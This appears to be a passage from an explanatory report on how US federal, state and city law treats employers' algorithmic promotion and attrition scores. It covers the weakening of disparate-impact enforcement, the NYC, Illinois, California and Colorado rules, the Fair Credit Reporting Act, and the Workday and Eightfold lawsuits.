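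Since 1991, Title VII has banned employers from adjusting the results of "employment related tests", or using different cut-offs, by race or sex when choosing people for promotion. If a court counted a promotion score as such a test, it would probably reject separate thresholds for men and women, as well as Anderson and colleagues' correction, which raised every woman's score. An employer that finds a gap between groups is safer redesigning the model before using it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that threw out a firefighters' promotion exam because of the racial pattern in the results, but said employers may consider fairness when they design a test.

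Other federal laws restrict the use of particular features. The Family and Medical Leave Act, for example, bars employers from counting protected leave against an employee in decisions such as promotions. If eight weeks of such leave raised Dana's attrition score, and her manager passed her over because of the score, she could have a claim even if the model treated men and women alike.

### The federal retreat

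In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) quotes the order's aim of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible".

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, followed in September. According to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025), an internal memo told staff to close by the end of the month nearly all pending charges based only on disparate impact. The workers would get letters allowing them to sue within 90 days. Seyfarth adds that the agency withdrew its 2022 guidance on AI and disability discrimination, and cut many of the statisticians and labour economists such cases depend on.

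The Justice Department went further in June 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional. Knappenberger reports that the office would treat selection procedures such as aptitude tests as job-related by default, and hold employers liable only where a practice suggests a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Few promotion models would fail that test, because an employer that trains one on biased promotions usually doesn't intend the model to discriminate and may not know that it does.

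In July the EEOC also voted to scrap the annual report in which larger employers count their staff by race, sex and type of job, according to *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied* (Morrissette, 2026), an opinion piece opposing the change. The report doesn't record promotions, but it can show outsiders that a company has many women in junior jobs and few in senior ones.

Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintentional discrimination. These are presumably the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. If they were withdrawn, plaintiffs' experts could still use the rule's arithmetic, since nothing stops a court from considering it.

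### What employees can still do

Title VII is still in force. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, and neither an executive order nor a Justice Department opinion binds the courts. Venable's *Another Blow to Disparate Impact* (2025) confirms that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims. Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair, calls traditional civil rights law one of the few existing tools for holding employers accountable when automated systems violate workers' rights (*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, 2026).

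Suing without the EEOC's help is harder. The EEOC can demand an employer's records before a lawsuit, whereas an employee has to pay a lawyer and a statistician and can usually get the records only after filing one. She also has to file a charge with the EEOC within 180 or 300 days of the decision, depending on the state, and may miss that deadline if she doesn't know that a model scored her.

The largest current case, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns hiring but could also affect promotion tools. Job applicants are suing the software company instead of the employers that turned them down. In 2024 the court let them argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that the company must also face claims under California law.

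On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge not to let the applicants sue as a class and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age discrimination claim. Workday argues that it made none of the decisions and that each customer configures the software differently, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Employees who challenged a promotion tool sold to many companies would probably face the same objections. If each had to sue alone, the cost of analysing the model could easily exceed what a missed promotion was worth.

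### State and city rules

Several states and one city have added rules of their own. Most of them cover promotion scores, but their treatment of attrition scores varies.

| Rule and start date | Does it reach an attrition score? | What the employer must do | What the employee may demand | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 (July 2023) | Only if the score screens people for promotion | Get a yearly bias audit, publish a summary, give notice | Information about the data used | The city |
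| Illinois, HB 3773 (January 2026) | Yes, if it influences training, promotion or other terms of employment | Avoid discriminatory effects, give notice | Notice that the employer uses AI | The state; employees can sue |
| California civil-rights rules (October 2025) | Yes, if it helps decide who gets a job benefit | Avoid discriminatory effects, keep records for four years | No special right to an explanation | The state; employees can sue |
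| California privacy rules on automated decisions (January 2027) | Only if it largely replaces human judgement in a significant decision | Give notice, offer an opt-out or an appeal | An explanation | The state |
| California, SB 947 (July 2027) | Only in discipline and dismissal | Have a person corroborate the score | A description of her own data | The state and public prosecutors |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 (January 2027) | Probably, if it influences pay or promotion | Give notice, explain adverse outcomes | Correction and human review | The attorney general |

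### New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers tools that screen job applicants or employees up for promotion. An independent auditor must calculate either how often people in each group are selected or how often they score above the median, and compare the rates by sex, by race, and by sex and race combined. The employer must tell employees who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool on them.

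The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although that figure might help somebody sue under Title VII. The audit doesn't cover age or disability, and it doesn't measure whether the tool makes more mistakes about one group than another.

The law also doesn't cover many promotion scores. Under the city's rules, it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to override other conclusions. A committee that gave the score and the supervisor's rating equal weight would need no audit.

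Few employers seem to have published an audit. In 2024, researchers led by Lucas Wright of Cornell University reported that students had checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The rest didn't necessarily break the law, because some had no such tool and others could decide for themselves that the law didn't cover theirs. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

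### Illinois

Illinois's HB 3773 added AI to the state's main discrimination law. It bans employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in hiring, promotion, selection for training, discipline, dismissal or other terms of employment. This list fits attrition scores unusually well because it includes everyday decisions about current employees. If Dana's manager used her score to keep her off a course, the law would cover that decision even though nobody had considered her for promotion.

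The act defines AI broadly enough to cover most models that learn from past resignations, probably including logistic regression. It also forbids using zip codes as a proxy for a protected trait. A model that used commuting distance instead could still break the act's general rule if this disadvantaged one ethnic group.

The employer must tell employees that it uses AI for these purposes. It doesn't have to audit the model or show anyone their score, so an employee may have little evidence for a complaint. But she can file a charge with the Illinois Department of Human Rights and later go to court, a right that New York's audit requirement and Colorado's notice requirement don't in themselves give her.

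### California

California has three overlapping sets of rules. Its civil-rights regulations apply ordinary discrimination law to any computer process, including scoring, that makes or helps make a decision about a job benefit. The regulations don't require bias testing, but employers have a reason to do it before anyone complains, because a court can consider whether they tested, how good the testing was and how they responded to the results.

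California's privacy law gives employees of larger private companies the right to ask for their personal information, a right that is rarer in America. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that personal information includes inferences a business has drawn about a person. Dana could therefore probably obtain her 43 percent score from a covered employer, however her manager uses it, but the employer wouldn't have to reveal trade secrets such as the formula.

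The new rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They cover promotion, pay and dismissal, but only where technology replaces or substantially replaces a person's judgement. The rules apply if Dana's score keeps a promotion committee from ever opening her file, but not if her manager understands the attrition score, weighs it with other information and has the authority to ignore it. An employer that systematically observes staff to predict their behaviour, for example with location trackers, must carry out a risk assessment even if a manager makes the decision.

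California also came close to banning most uses of attrition scores. In June 2026 a bill, SB 947, would have stopped employers from predicting a worker's "behavior, beliefs, or intentions" to make decisions about matters such as promotion and training. The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis for legislators, listed the probability that a worker will quit among its examples of workplace predictions. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026) had already said that the ban targeted tools that forecast "turnover risk".

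The ban would have ruled out good uses as well as bad ones, since an employer could not have used a score to decide who was overdue for a raise. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, and the version Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September does not include the ban.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers only discipline and dismissal. From July 2027 an employer can't rely on software alone for these decisions. If the employer relies primarily on a score, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer must tell the employee in writing. This might help Dana if her employer used attrition scores to choose whom to dismiss, but not if it stopped training her.

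The review is also weaker than it was in June, when the bill required an independent investigation. The final version lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the score. A reviewer could confirm that Dana has waited three years for a raise and lives 20 km away without learning whether she plans to leave. The penalty is $500 per violation, and legislators dropped a provision that would have let workers sue for damages themselves.

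The final text of SB 947 still forbids an employer to "predict and take adverse action" against workers for exercising legal rights such as joining a union. This wording may allow the prediction itself if the employer takes no adverse action based on it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) describes a product, Perceptryx, that predicts both retention risk and vulnerability to union organising. A separate law, AB 1883, restricts AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

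### Colorado

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never applied it. The state postponed its start from February to June 2026, and the law faced a challenge in federal court, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Colorado's original AI law would have required employers to try to prevent discrimination by their systems. The replacement drops that duty (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the requirement for impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). Employers will have to explain individual decisions, but this law won't require them to check for patterns of discrimination across their workforce.

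Colorado's AI law applies when technology "materially influences" an important decision, which can include ranking or scoring people. Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* advises employers to check the tools they use for promotion, pay and performance management. According to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), employers must give notice beforehand and, within 30 days of an adverse outcome, explain the decision and the technology's part in it; employees can correct inaccurate data and ask for a meaningful human review.

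These rights fit promotion decisions better than attrition scores. An employee who is passed over for promotion knows there was a decision to explain. If an attrition score leads her manager to offer someone else a retention bonus, she may never learn that a decision was made, and it is less clear that she has suffered an adverse outcome.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 employers will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement. The detailed rules were still in draft at a hearing on 26 October. The attorney general's office said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, which Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber wanted a delay of at least twelve months after the final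 rules, because a promise of leniency doesn't bind the state.

### Federal attempts to override the states

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws, including through a December 2025 executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge them in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so employers still have to comply unless Congress or a court intervenes. In late November 2026, Zweifel-Keegan expected the Colorado and California rules to start on time. But Goodwin names federal pressure among the concerns that led Colorado to rewrite its law.

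Congress has not passed a law to fill the gap. The No Robot Bosses Act, which senators introduced in 2023, would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems for employment decisions, but it lapsed without a vote.

### When a score is a consumer report

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 may give employees stronger rights if an outside company supplies the score. The act applies to consumer reports, which can be any information about someone's character, reputation or personal characteristics that a reporting agency provides for employment purposes, including "promotion, reassignment or retention as an employee".

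An employer would need Dana's written permission to get such a report on her. Her consent would have the same weakness as consent elsewhere at work, but the employer would also have to give her a copy of the report and a summary of her rights before using it against her. She could dispute errors, and the agency would have to follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible. People can also sue, and damages for a wilful violation are between $100 and $1,000 per person even without proof of loss, or $1 million to $10 million for 10,000 employees.

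The act doesn't normally cover a score that the employer's own analysts calculate from its own records. It is much more likely to cover hiQ's Keeper product, because hiQ collected people's career profiles and sold employers predictions about who might leave. Software that a supplier provides but the employer runs on its own data falls between these two cases, and whether the act covers it is disputed.

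In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees the Fair Credit Reporting Act, published guidance saying that scores from outside companies could be consumer reports. It listed estimates of the probability that a worker will leave among the products such companies offered. The bureau withdrew the guidance in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The statute hasn't changed, but employees can no longer cite the agency's support for this reading.

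A lawsuit filed on 20 January 2026 may settle part of the question. Two job applicants sued Eightfold, whose match scores employers may also use for their own staff. They allege that it secretly produced reports on applicants, with scores for their "likelihood of success", without the disclosures, permission and chance to dispute errors that the act requires (Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*). They also allege that Eightfold compiles data from online sources, including social media profiles (Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants*, 2026).

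In April Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that it supplies software that employers build into their own systems for internal use, and that it is not a consumer reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The court does not appear to have published a ruling yet. The outcome may depend largely on whether Eightfold only analyses what applicants and employers provide or adds information it has gathered itself. The case is about hiring, but the act also treats promotion as an employment purpose, so a win for the applicants would help employees whose promotion scores come from a similar supplier. A win for Eightfold on its software argument would not necessarily protect a company like hiQ, which gathered the profiles itself.
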